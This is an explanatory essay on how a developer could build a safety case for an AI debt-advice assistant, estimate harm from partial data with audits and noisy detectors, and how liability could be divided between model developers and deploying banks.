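A test can prove that a fault exists much more easily than it can prove that there are none. The debt adviser needed only 20 replies to find a fault. If all 20 had been right, the developer would have learned only about those replies and others very like them.

Tests are also good for comparing a new version of a model with the old one, provided the questions and system prompts stay the same. The comparison is more reliable than either score alone because both versions answer the same questions, even if those questions are unrealistic. But it could still miss a change that affects only real conversations.

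A developer can go further and claim that its model is free of a known defect under stated conditions. For example, it could tell the software firm that it tested version B with the system prompt supplied on 1 June and no connected tools, and that the model put council tax ahead of the credit card in all 2,000 test conversations in which the customer mentioned both. The bank can check that claim and see when it stops applying, such as when the firm connects the assistant to customers' accounts.

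The claim would not cover the customer who forgets to mention her council tax. To cover her, the developer would need to test whether the assistant asks about other bills before it answers. Even then, the results would not show that customers pay the right bill or that fewer of them are visited by bailiffs. The first would take a trial with real people, and the second would take follow-up. Evidence from trials and follow-up applies most directly to customers and products like the ones studied, so the developer would have to argue that those at the next bank are similar enough, and check by monitoring the assistant once it is in use.

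## How would a developer build its case, and what would it prove?

If a developer uses a trial at one bank to support a claim about another, it has to explain why the two banks are alike. It can do so in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety or compliance to the evidence for it. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

### How an assurance case works

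Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that the car, healthcare and high-rise building sectors have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Most work on AI safety cases concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, but the method would suit debt advice too.

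*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the debt-help assistant, the objective might be that customers do not lose money by paying their bills in the wrong order. The evidence would include the 2,000 test conversations in which the model put council tax ahead of the credit card. The scope would name the model version, the system prompt and any connected tools. The argument would have to explain why right answers in those tests are a reason to expect them for the bank's customers.

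Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for giving no reasoning to connect its evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack. Many engineers draw their cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which runs from the main claim through smaller claims to the evidence for each. A missing step is easier to spot in a diagram than in a long written document.

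A reviewer can then look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail even if the evidence for it is sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives as a possible defeater that part of a case about cyberattacks considers only financial harm. In the debt case, an obvious defeater is that every simulated customer in the tests mentioned her council tax. The developer would have to answer that objection with more tests or narrow its claim.

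The most serious criticism of assurance cases is that the developer writes them and knows which conclusion it wants. Safety engineers call a case "paper safety" when it merely confirms a decision the company has already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case starts during design and continues until the product is withdrawn, so that the evidence can change the product. That is a good answer for companies that work this way, but someone reading the finished document may not be able to tell whether the company did.

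### A case for the debt-help assistant

Suppose the developer supplies version B of its model to many UK banks, lenders and charities, all of which run debt-help assistants. It wants one case that covers them all. It defines harm as a customer losing the right to pay council tax by instalments after following an assistant's advice. The case might consist of five claims, with invented targets:

| Claim | Main evidence | Who holds it |
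|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour: version B asks about other bills and puts council tax ahead of credit cards | Tests with stated prompts and tools | Developer |
| Instructions: deployers know how to set up version B for debt advice, and do so | Dated guidance; checks on the finished assistants | Developer for the guidance; deployers for the checks |
| Detection: the developer learns within 30 days if bad advice becomes more common | Deployers' reports; staff reviews of sampled replies | Mostly deployers |
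| Correction: the developer fixes a confirmed fault within 14 days, and deployers contact the customers affected | Fault log and new test results; customer records | Developer for the model; deployers for the customers |
| Outcomes: no more than 0.5% of conversations end in harm | Follow-up of customers | Deployers |

Under a duty to take reasonable steps, the developer's case would depend mainly on the first four claims because they concern conduct. The outcomes claim would still matter because it shows whether those steps were enough.

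The developer can prove that it sent its guidance, but that doesn't prove the software firm followed it. With little effort, it could improve the evidence by sending each deployer 50 standard questions to run on the finished assistant and asking for the answers. If an assistant put the credit card first, the developer would know, before many customers used it, that the setup had gone wrong.

The 30-day target for detection needs a reason. The bank in the reporting example handled 125,000 conversations a quarter, or nearly 1,400 a day. If an update raised the share of wrong replies from 1.5% to 4.5%, the assistant would give about 40 more wrong replies a day, or more than 1,200 over 30 days. The developer could test whether 30 days is realistic by planting wrong replies among those the bank's staff review and counting how many the staff report.

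The bank may write its own case, and the two cases need to fit together. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a company called RobotCorp that uses an AI coding agent. RobotCorp assures the agent as configured, but treats the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent as part of the environment, which it relies on without assuring. That boundary is sensible for a deployer, but it becomes a problem if the developer's case also assumes that the deployer has checked everything important, because each company is then relying on work that neither has done.

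Safety engineers also expect a person or organisation to accept the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. Feakins and colleagues call them the risk owner. In the debt case, the developer could accept the risk that version B occasionally gives a wrong answer in the tested setup, but not, sensibly, the risk from a prompt it has never seen.

### Customers the developer cannot see

The outcomes claim is the hardest to support because the developer has evidence about only some of the conversations. Call the visible share *v* and the harm rate within it *p*. The harm rate in the rest is unknown, so call it *u*. The overall harm rate, *h*, is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of use:

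h = vp + (1 − v)u

Without further information, *u* could be anything from 0, if no unseen conversation ended in harm, to 1, if they all did. So the overall rate must lie in this range:

vp ≤ h ≤ vp + (1 − v)

Suppose that deployers with 60% of the conversations follow up with their customers and find a harm rate of 0.2%. The overall harm rate could then be anywhere from 0.12% (0.6 × 0.2%), if none of the other conversations caused harm, to 40.12%, if all of them did. The developer therefore cannot use this evidence to show that the rate is below a ceiling of 0.5%.

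*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), derives the same bounds and uses missing data as a test of how well AI can reason. The width of the range equals the share of outcomes nobody observed, so more data of the same kind doesn't narrow it. If the visible deployers followed up ten times as many customers, the developer would know the 0.2% more precisely but nothing more about the other 40%. To support the 0.5% ceiling from visible data alone, it would need to see about 99.7% of the conversations.

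The alternative is to make an assumption about the unseen conversations:

| Assumption about the unseen harm rate | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% to 40.12% |
| At most five times the visible rate | 0.12% to 0.52% |
| At most twice the visible rate | 0.12% to 0.28% |
| The same as the visible rate | 0.2% |

The last row is the most tempting because it produces a single number. Dominitz and Manski note that researchers routinely make this kind of assumption, often without good grounds, and that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls it "wishful extrapolation" to extend a result using an assumption nobody can defend. A developer would be doing this if it quoted 0.2% as the harm rate for all its deployers.

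The middle rows are what Dominitz and Manski call bounded-variation assumptions. They use them for US election polls, where often fewer than 2% of the people contacted respond. A pollster may not know how the others will vote but may be able to defend a limit on how much they differ from those who respond.

The "five times" assumption is weaker than assuming no difference, but it still needs its own evidence. Unseen deployers may be worse than the visible ones, perhaps because they have no staff to check replies. They may also be better, since a cautious bank may both refuse to share data and test its assistant thoroughly. The developer could work out the harm rates of late-reporting deployers for the months before they joined. If one had been eight times as bad as the others, a limit of five would not look safe. If none had been more than twice as bad, the limit would look fairly safe, though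 deployers that never report may still differ from those that eventually do.

The result is also sensitive to the exact limit. A factor of five puts the upper bound at 0.52%, just over the ceiling. A factor of 4.75 would meet the developer's target, so a regulator should be suspicious if the developer chose that factor.

### What a random audit adds

The developer could replace the assumption with a sample of the unseen conversations. To keep the overall rate at or below 0.5%, it needs:

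0.12% + 0.4u ≤ 0.5%

so *u* must be no more than 0.95%. An auditor could choose conversations at random from the unseen deployers' records and have the deployers find out what happened to those customers.

If the true harm rate is *u*, the chance of finding no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* of roughly 3/u, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. Here, if the auditor checks 316 (about 3/0.0095) independent, randomly chosen cases and finds no harm, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the unseen rate is at most 0.95%. A few hundred phone calls would reduce the upper bound from 40.12% to 0.5%.

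Cases from the same deployer are not fully independent, though. If a software firm writes a bad system prompt, all its customers are at risk, so 20 conversations from one assistant contain less information than one conversation from each of 20 assistants. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same problem with patients who share a doctor, and warns that ignoring it makes results look more precise than they are.

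The usual correction multiplies the sample by a "design effect", which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as:

1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here, *m* is the number of cases from each deployer, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those cases are, from 0 (no more alike than any other cases) to 1 (identical). With 20 cases per deployer and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the auditor needs about 916 cases from 46 deployers, instead of 316 cases.

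It is better to visit more deployers and take fewer cases from each. With five cases per deployer, the design effect falls to 1.4, and about 442 cases from 89 deployers would be enough. The correlation is an estimate. The educational paper reports that most values are between 0 and 0.2, but those come from groups of people, not copies of the same software. If every conversation at a deployer had the same outcome, the auditor would need 316 deployers however many cases it took from each.

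A developer should also plan for the audit finding harm. Even if the unseen deployers are exactly as good as the visible ones, with a harm rate of 0.2%, there is a 47% chance that 316 independent cases will include at least one harm, and the audit would then no longer support the ceiling. With 1,000 independent cases, the audit could find up to four harms and still support the ceiling, and deployers this good would pass about 95% of the time. A larger audit therefore protects a good developer as well as the public. The auditor must fix the sample size in advance, because a developer that could keep adding cases until the result improved would eventually pass by chance.

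Refusals raise the upper bound much more than clustering does. Suppose deployers with a quarter of the unseen use, or 10% of the total, refuse the audit. Nothing is known about their customers, so the upper bound on the overall rate rises to just over 10%, even if the audit of everyone else finds no problems. Customers who don't answer the phone create the same gap on a smaller scale. The developer therefore needs a contractual right to audit before it works on the statistics. For an open-weight model, nobody has a complete list of deployers to sample from.

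### When the detector makes mistakes

Following up with customers is expensive, so a developer or deployer will often use software to flag conversations that probably ended badly. The software will miss some harm and raise some false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

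true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detector flags 0.5% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.7%, the estimated harm rate is 0.002 ÷ 0.797, or about 0.25%. In 100,000 conversations, about 251 would be harmful. The detector would catch 201 of them, miss 50, and flag 299 harmless conversations. The estimated harm rate is about half the flagged rate because most flags are false alarms.

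The correction depends heavily on the detector's specificity. If the specificity were 99.6%, the estimated harm rate would fall to 0.13%, and at 99.8% it would rise to 0.38%. To measure a specificity of 99.7% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 11,500 harmless conversations. A developer that checked only a few hundred could justify a wide range of harm rates.

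Pinterest has dealt with this problem at a much larger scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples content every day and uses a language model to judge whether it breaks the site's rules. If only 0.1% of views go to such content, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. Pinterest estimates the model's error rates on random subsamples of the same data, because a conveniently chosen set of examples can misstate them. The system also oversamples risky content and then gives it less weight in the total, which lets reviewers see more violations while keeping the result unbiased. An auditor could use the same method to find more harmful debt conversations with the same number of phone calls.

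A weak detector's errors are harder to correct for. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked agents handling customers' transactions in live use, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but that gave almost no information about how many were defective. If the debt detector had a sensitivity of 20% instead of 80%, the same 0.5% flagged rate would imply a true rate of about 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity are poor, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

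These errors affect the rest of the calculation. If the harm rate at the visible deployers were 0.25% instead of 0.2%, the unseen rate could be no higher than 0.875%, and the random audit would need 343 independent cases.

To estimate harm from conversations alone, the developer would have to compare the detector's flags with what happened to customers a bank had followed up. Without that comparison, the corrected figure is a rate of bad advice, and the developer should label it that way.

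### What an outside auditor could verify

Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and a developer elsewhere could hire an auditor voluntarily. How much the audit proves depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
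|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks and mostly trusts the company's statements | Gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months rerunning some of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas it did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Has access to everything for several years, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
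| 4 | Verifies continuously, including the hardware, and assumes the company may cheat | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They recommended the first as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

At the second level, an auditor could give useful support to the debt case. It could rerun some of the 2,000 test conversations, check that the developer had not left out bad results, and read the fault log to see whether corrections took 14 days. It could also compare the model it tested with the one now answering customers, which outsiders cannot do from what developers publish. These checks would give it enough evidence for an opinion on the model's behaviour, the guidance sent to deployers, and the developer's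 part in detection and correction.

An auditor would not have enough evidence for an opinion on outcomes, because the banks hold that evidence. Under the international financial auditing standard ISA 705, an auditor that cannot get enough evidence must qualify its opinion, or decline to give one if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole. Brundage and colleagues cite that standard and its US counterpart, AS 3105, in arguing that AI auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. A bank's duty of confidentiality is a good reason, so the fair response would be for the auditor to state that it has no opinion on the outcomes claim. A developer that advertised such an audit as proof of good outcomes would mislead people.

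An auditor can also reach a conclusion that is true of what they examined but not of the product. For example, they might test version B with the developer's recommended prompt when most banks have written their own. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and suggest that every audit conclusion should list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes. The opinion on version B would then expire when the developer released version C.

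*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering the whole chain. Its method sets out what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities should each contribute, and gives the assessor questions to ask them. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. Both tools were single applications, so the assessor could hope to speak to most of the people involved. That would also be possible for one bank's assistant, but not for a general-purpose model with thousands of deployers.

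Kim and colleagues look at both processes and results because each provides only partial information, and they do not try to prove that a good process causes good results. A developer's excellent procedures would therefore support its claims about effort but not its claim about outcomes.

An auditor also needs criteria to audit against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, and that experts have not reached a stable consensus on general-purpose ones. Criteria are easier to find for debt advice because charities already publish the order in which to pay bills. The auditor could use that list without needing a general theory of what makes a model safe.

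### Signs of a weak case

Financial firms have been making cases about their customers' outcomes since the Consumer Duty began. The FCA reviewed reports from 180 firms in *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024), and many of the weaknesses it found could easily appear in a developer's case.

Relying on a convenience sample is one of the easiest flaws to hide, because the sample can be very large. Data from deployers that volunteered is as unreliable a guide to other deployers as chats from the developer's own app. Financial firms have similar trouble monitoring outcomes for customers they reach through other firms. Regulation Tomorrow reported in April 2026 that the FCA had found that monitoring along distribution chains was often weak, especially where firms relied on intermediaries or outsourcing.

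A missing denominator is easier to spot, as in "We received only nine complaints". Even with a denominator, complaints are a poor measure of frequency. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of harmful content on Pinterest was only weakly correlated with confirmed reports from users.

A claim that nobody found any harm needs the same scrutiny. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A bank that phoned customers three days after they used the assistant would find almost no harm, because the council would not yet have withdrawn anyone's right to pay by instalments.

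An average can hide a high rate of harm in a small group. Suppose 5% of the assistant's conversations are with vulnerable customers and 3% of those end in harm, compared with 0.05% of the others. The average is about 0.2%, the same as the visible rate in the earlier example, though the vulnerable customers are 60 times as likely to be harmed. The random audit would not reveal much about them either, because only about 16 of its 316 cases would involve vulnerable customers. To support the same limit for that group, the auditor would need 316 cases from it.

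Even a separate figure for vulnerable customers may be too broad. The FCA found that some board reports treated vulnerability as a "catch all" category. In its later review of outcomes monitoring, it described a firm that had combined customers with health problems, money problems and recent life events because the numbers were small. A person with depression and a person who has just lost her job may need a debt assistant to help them in quite different ways. Other firms had the right data and ignored it. One described in detail its work to support vulnerable customers, while its own figures indicated that fewer than half of them were getting good outcomes.

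The last sign is that the developer has no record of what it did about the problems it found. In the monitoring review, some firms could not trace an issue from its discovery to a decision, an action and a result. One collected relevant data but could not consistently show who had discussed it, what they had decided or when they had acted. A fault log should record all of this, along with the results of new tests, the date the developer told deployers and whether the error rate fell afterwards.

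A regulator should worry more about a log with no faults than one with 40, because a model that talks to thousands of people in debt will make mistakes. The FCA thought the best board reports came from firms that understood the limits of their data and had a plan to fill any important gaps. To do the same, the developer would state in its case that it has no evidence about 40% of the conversations, name the deployers that have agreed to an audit, and give the date by which it expects the results.

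## How far up the supply chain should responsibility reach?

If the developer has no evidence about 40% of the conversations, someone must still be responsible for the customers in them. At present that is usually the bank, but lawmakers could divide the responsibility differently. Most proposals amount to one of four rules.

### The deployer alone answers for outcomes

The simplest rule makes the deployer responsible for everything the product does to its customers, whoever built the model. UK financial regulation comes close to this. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) criticised the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England for a "wait and see" approach to AI. All three rejected the criticism in April and replied that existing rules already apply to AI (FIN, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026). Those rules mostly bind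 the financial firm. Mills found that no firm wanted to change the accountability model of the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm's business.

Some engineers who build AI systems take the same view. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. One, who worked on machine translation, said the final responsibility lay with the client that deploys the service. Another compared his work to making the equipment that produces pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels.

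There is a good case for this rule. The customer in arrears knows who her bank is, and she shouldn't have to work out which of three other companies caused her loss. The bank chose to offer the assistant and can switch it off. A UK regulator can also reach the bank easily, whereas the developer may be abroad, as Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*. And a bank that has to answer for everything has a strong reason to demand tests and information from its suppliers.

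A firm's suppliers can refuse its requests. A credit union, for example, is not going to persuade a leading developer to retrain its model. TheCityUK told the FCA that financial firms may lack both information about major technology providers and leverage over them, and asked supervisors to take this into account. TheCityUK represents firms that would benefit from such leniency, but Brown, who wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, makes the same point about small companies, which may have little power to negotiate a large supplier's contract.

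### Each company answers for what it controls

Brown proposes four principles for regulators to use in dividing responsibility: what information each company can provide, who has the best incentives to deal with a risk, who can deal with it most effectively, and what contracts can settle. When a deployer uses a model through an API, only the developer can change the model or its training data, so Brown thinks a regulator with the legal power could make the developer primarily responsible for the risks. He also cites a 2022 open letter in which European civil society groups argued that putting every obligation on downstream companies would make AI less safe, though they thought those companies were still the right ones to handle human oversight and testing for a particular use.

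*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the regulated firm that uses the AI. In the debt-help case, the developer would be responsible for how the model ranks debts when it has no instructions for ranking them, the software firm for its instructions, and the bank for its choice of whom to offer the assistant to.

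Limiting each company's responsibility to what it controls seems fair, because no company has to answer for another's mistake, but companies tend to define their own control narrowly. Widder and Nafus found that engineers readily acknowledged harms but regarded addressing them as somebody else's job, almost always elsewhere in the supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists such gaps between organisations among the conditions that make accountability for AI unachievable.

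Some faults also belong to no single company. Suppose the model ranks debts correctly when the customer has listed them, and normally asks about other bills. The software firm instructs it to keep replies short and avoid follow-up questions, which is sensible for most customer service. A customer then mentions only a credit card, and the assistant tells them to pay it. The developer and the software firm can each say that their part worked as designed.

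### The developer has set duties and must look for harm

A third rule would require the developer to carry out process duties, such as testing and documentation, to make reasonable efforts to learn whether its model harms people, and to act on what it finds. The developer would not be liable just because harm occurred. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already imposes similar duties for systemic risks, and this rule would extend them to ordinary losses such as bailiffs' fees.

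Brown supports much of what this would need. He wants feedback loops that report errors up the chain to whichever company can act on them. He also quotes a proposal from Stanford researchers that developers notify everyone downstream when they update or retire a model.

The rule removes much of the advantage of not looking, and it requires only things a developer can do. A regulator could enforce it before many people had lost money. But it would not compensate the customer, and it could turn into paperwork, like the Massachusetts plans for using fewer toxic chemicals.

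### The developer pays whether or not it was at fault

The fourth rule is strict liability, which requires a company to pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Brown cites the legal scholar Anat Lior, who concluded in 2021 that strict liability is the best regime for harm caused by AI. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, others have reached the same conclusion because it is hard to blame anyone when many people contributed to a system.

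The classic argument for making manufacturers pay without proof of carelessness comes from a 1944 case in which a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that the manufacturer should pay because it could anticipate such hazards and spread the cost among its customers through the price. The argument suits AI quite well, because a bank customer has little hope of proving what a developer did wrong in training, and a developer that has to pay anyway gains much less from not knowing what happens downstream.

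Even under strict liability, she would have to show that the advice was wrong, that she followed it, and that she would otherwise have paid the council.

Developers have accepted some responsibilities more readily than others. The Treasury Committee (2025) published replies from AI providers that October. According to Radmore's summary, *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*, the largest providers expected the Treasury to designate them as critical third parties and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating existing oversight. That regime concerns whether a service keeps running, so supporting it does not commit them to anything on the quality of debt advice.

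In a 2024 letter about a California bill, Anthropic argued that the state should focus on holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing their precautions. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise in their contracts to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, but make no comparable general promise about bad advice. The difference makes commercial sense, because a developer chooses its training data but has much less control over what a bank's AI assistant tells people.

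### A £2 million repair

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, offered a way to choose between rules like these. He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, so the loss should usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff reformulated the test to identify the party best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it and act on the comparison.

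Suppose version B of the model puts credit card debts ahead of council tax in all 500 products that use it for debt advice. The developer could correct the model for £2 million. Otherwise, each deployer would have to spend £20,000 on new instructions, filters and tests, a total of £10 million. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, by £8 million.

Local repairs would be cheaper with fewer than 100 deployers, so somebody has to count the affected products before deciding who should repair the fault. The £2 million should also include any damage the correction does elsewhere, such as making the model worse at advising people in countries where other debts take priority.

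Even when one party can clearly make a repair most cheaply, it may have no reason to act. Suppose the fault would cost customers £6 million before the developer retired version B, or £12,000 per deployer. If only the deployers were liable, each could either spend £20,000 on a repair or pay £12,000 in compensation. A deployer that considered only its own costs would leave the fault alone. Customers would then lose £6 million, although the developer could have repaired the fault for £2 million.

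In theory, the deployers could pay the developer to make the repair. A contribution of £4,000 each would cover it and save each deployer £12,000 in compensation. But they would first have to discover that they all had the same fault, and each would prefer the others to pay. When it is unclear who can avoid a loss most cheaply, Calabresi suggested placing the loss on whoever can most easily pay or persuade others to prevent it. Here that is again the developer, because it can change its prices or terms for all 500 deployers at once.

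Strict liability might not produce a repair either, because customers who don't realise that the advice was wrong are unlikely to claim. If only 10% of the losses led to successful claims, the developer would expect to pay £600,000, which is less than the repair would cost. The repair would save the developer money only if more than a third of the losses led to successful claims. Strict liability therefore works better for physical injuries, which people notice, than for losses from paying bills in the wrong order. A regulator that can enforce a duty to look for hidden losses is more useful in those cases than a right to sue.

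Suppose instead that version B ranks debts correctly, but one bank uses its arrears policy to instruct its assistant to steer people towards the bank's own credit card. Customers lose £200,000. The bank could rewrite the policy and retest the assistant for £20,000. The developer would first have to find the policy, and reading all 500 deployers' instructions at £4,000 each would cost £2 million. The bank is the cheapest cost avoider, and it also gains from the bad advice.

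The developer could perhaps train the model to refuse instructions that work against the customer. If hundreds of lenders had the same policy, one safeguard might be cheaper than hundreds of investigations. But the safeguard might block legitimate instructions, such as one to remind customers that a card payment is due.

| Rule | Shared fault in the model | One bank's arrears policy |
|---|---|---|
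| Deployer alone answers | No deployer has a financial reason to repair it | Bank corrects its policy |
| Each answers for what it controls | Developer repairs it, if it finds out | Bank corrects its policy |
| Set duties and a duty to look | Developer has to look for it and act | Bank corrects its policy under its own duties; developer passes on anything it learns |
| Developer liable regardless of fault | Developer repairs it if enough victims claim | Developer pays first, then tries to recover the money from the bank |

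### Component makers and expert buyers

Courts have faced similar problems with physical products for more than a century. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the owner. Brown uses the case to show that responsibility can pass up the chain, beyond a dealer who doesn't know how the car was made. But Buick had bought the wheel from another company. New York's highest court held Buick responsible because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect, and it left open whether the wheel's maker could also be liable. In the debt-help case, the software firm that assembled the product is most like Buick, and the developer is more like the wheel's maker.

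US courts later developed a rule for companies like the wheel's maker. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, makes the seller of a component liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes harm. The seller is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the company that chose the component is responsible. The reasoning is that suppliers should not have to police designs they had no part in.

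DuPont sold Teflon to a company called Vitek, which used it in jaw implants. Many of the implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt. The patients sued DuPont, but in 1996 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour because Teflon was safe in many other products and Vitek had designed the implant.

In the worked example, this rule gives the same result as Calabresi's test. The developer would be responsible for the shared fault, and the bank for its arrears policy. If the developer's engineers had helped the bank build that policy into the assistant, the developer might be responsible for the policy too.

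Under the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, a supplier can sometimes leave it to a buyer to warn the people who will use the product. The California Supreme Court explained the conditions in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). The supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to an expert buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also have good reason to rely on the buyer to warn users. The court ruled against the supplier in that case, which had sold asbestos.

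A bank can be an expert on debt without knowing that version B underrates council tax. A standard notice that the model can make mistakes is surely too vague to count as a warning about this flaw. A specific warning would be much better, but the developer would still need some reason to believe that the software firm had read it and told the bank.

These doctrines were developed for products that do not change after the supplier sells them. DuPont could not alter the Teflon in a patient's jaw, but the developer of a hosted model can change the model inside 500 products overnight. A bank that carefully tested version A is no longer an expert buyer once version B replaces it. US courts also generally judge whether a product was defective when it was sold, but the time of sale is hard to identify for a service that changes every few weeks. Treating each new version as a new sale would be sensible.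 The EU's Product Liability Directive partly does this by covering defects that arise from updates within the manufacturer's control.

Open-weight models fit the old rules better. A downloaded copy stays the same until the deployer replaces it, so the deployer can test it thoroughly and rely on the results.

It may also be hard to say when a model is defective. Brown describes the risk-utility test, in which US courts consider whether another design could have avoided the harm without making the product less useful or unnecessarily expensive. Version B would fail this test, because a £2 million correction would prevent £6 million of losses. Most real faults will not have such clear figures. The doctrines are also American and mostly concern physical injury, so they would not settle the debt-help customer's case in England. They are more useful as evidence that courts can divide responsibility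 between a supplier and an assembler.

### Ignorance and surveillance

If liability depends on what a developer knows, the developer has a reason to avoid finding out. The legal doctrine of wilful blindness already partly addresses this problem. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the patent. The court held that wilful blindness requires believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately acting to avoid learning it. English courts apply a similar idea called blind-eye knowledge.

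This would apply to a developer that suspected its model gave bad debt advice and cancelled a study so that nobody could confirm it. It would not apply to a developer that had never thought about debt, or to one that agreed to zero data retention because banks asked for it.

The interviews by Widder and Nafus suggest that this more innocent ignorance is common. They call it socially organised because the engineers could recognise harms once they stepped outside their roles, but their jobs directed their attention elsewhere. Several said that tracking what customers did would be impractical as the business grew. But other examples in the same interviews weaken that excuse. One company vetted its customers, and another required an email address to download a version of its software, which let the company contact the people who downloaded it.

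Under a duty to look, even an innocently ignorant developer would be judged on what a reasonable search would have found. Brown points to a precedent in the GDPR. A company that has to erase personal data it has published must take reasonable steps to notify others who are using the data, even if it can't find them all.

Critics of such a duty worry that developers would use it as a reason to read more private conversations. The objection is serious, especially as developers have commercial uses for the data. The law could reduce the risk by requiring developers to answer specific questions instead of collecting transcripts. A developer would have to test whether version B ranks debts correctly and count how many deployers have reported problems. The law could also ban developers from training on anything they collect under the duty.

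Some of the most useful records contain no conversations. Brown cites research suggesting that the most important way to hold AI systems to account will be to preserve a snapshot of the system as it was when the harm occurred, as already happens with self-driving vehicles. An investigator with a saved copy of version B could ask it the debt question again. To find rare harms, though, the bank's staff would still have to read some real conversations.

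### Small customers and open weights

Developers might respond to new duties by refusing to serve risky industries. Suppliers have done this before. After the litigation over jaw implants, DuPont and some other companies restricted sales of materials for permanent implants, even though DuPont had largely succeeded in court. Congress feared shortages and passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which shields most suppliers of such materials from claims over the finished implant.

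How likely developers are to withdraw depends on the sums involved. If the 500 deployers had 50 million conversations between them, £6 million of harm would come to 12p per conversation. A bank could afford that price rise, because a phone call with its staff costs far more. Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small customers. If checking each deployer cost the developer £5,000 a year, a bank that spent £1 million on the model would hardly notice the charge, but a debt charity that spent £3,000 would cost more to check than it paid. It would be better to require the developer to study each model version across many deployers, and to exempt the smallest deployers from individual checks.

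If developers did withdraw from regulated firms, people in debt might use a general chatbot instead. In Mills's consumer research, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. TheCityUK expects that people in financial distress may prefer an anonymous tool to a human adviser. It wants the FCA to move towards "same service, same regulation", so that a chatbot offering something like financial advice would face rules comparable to a bank's. Its members compete with those chatbots, so it has an interest in the outcome. But all four rules give the same result here, because a developer that runs its own chatbot is also the deployer.

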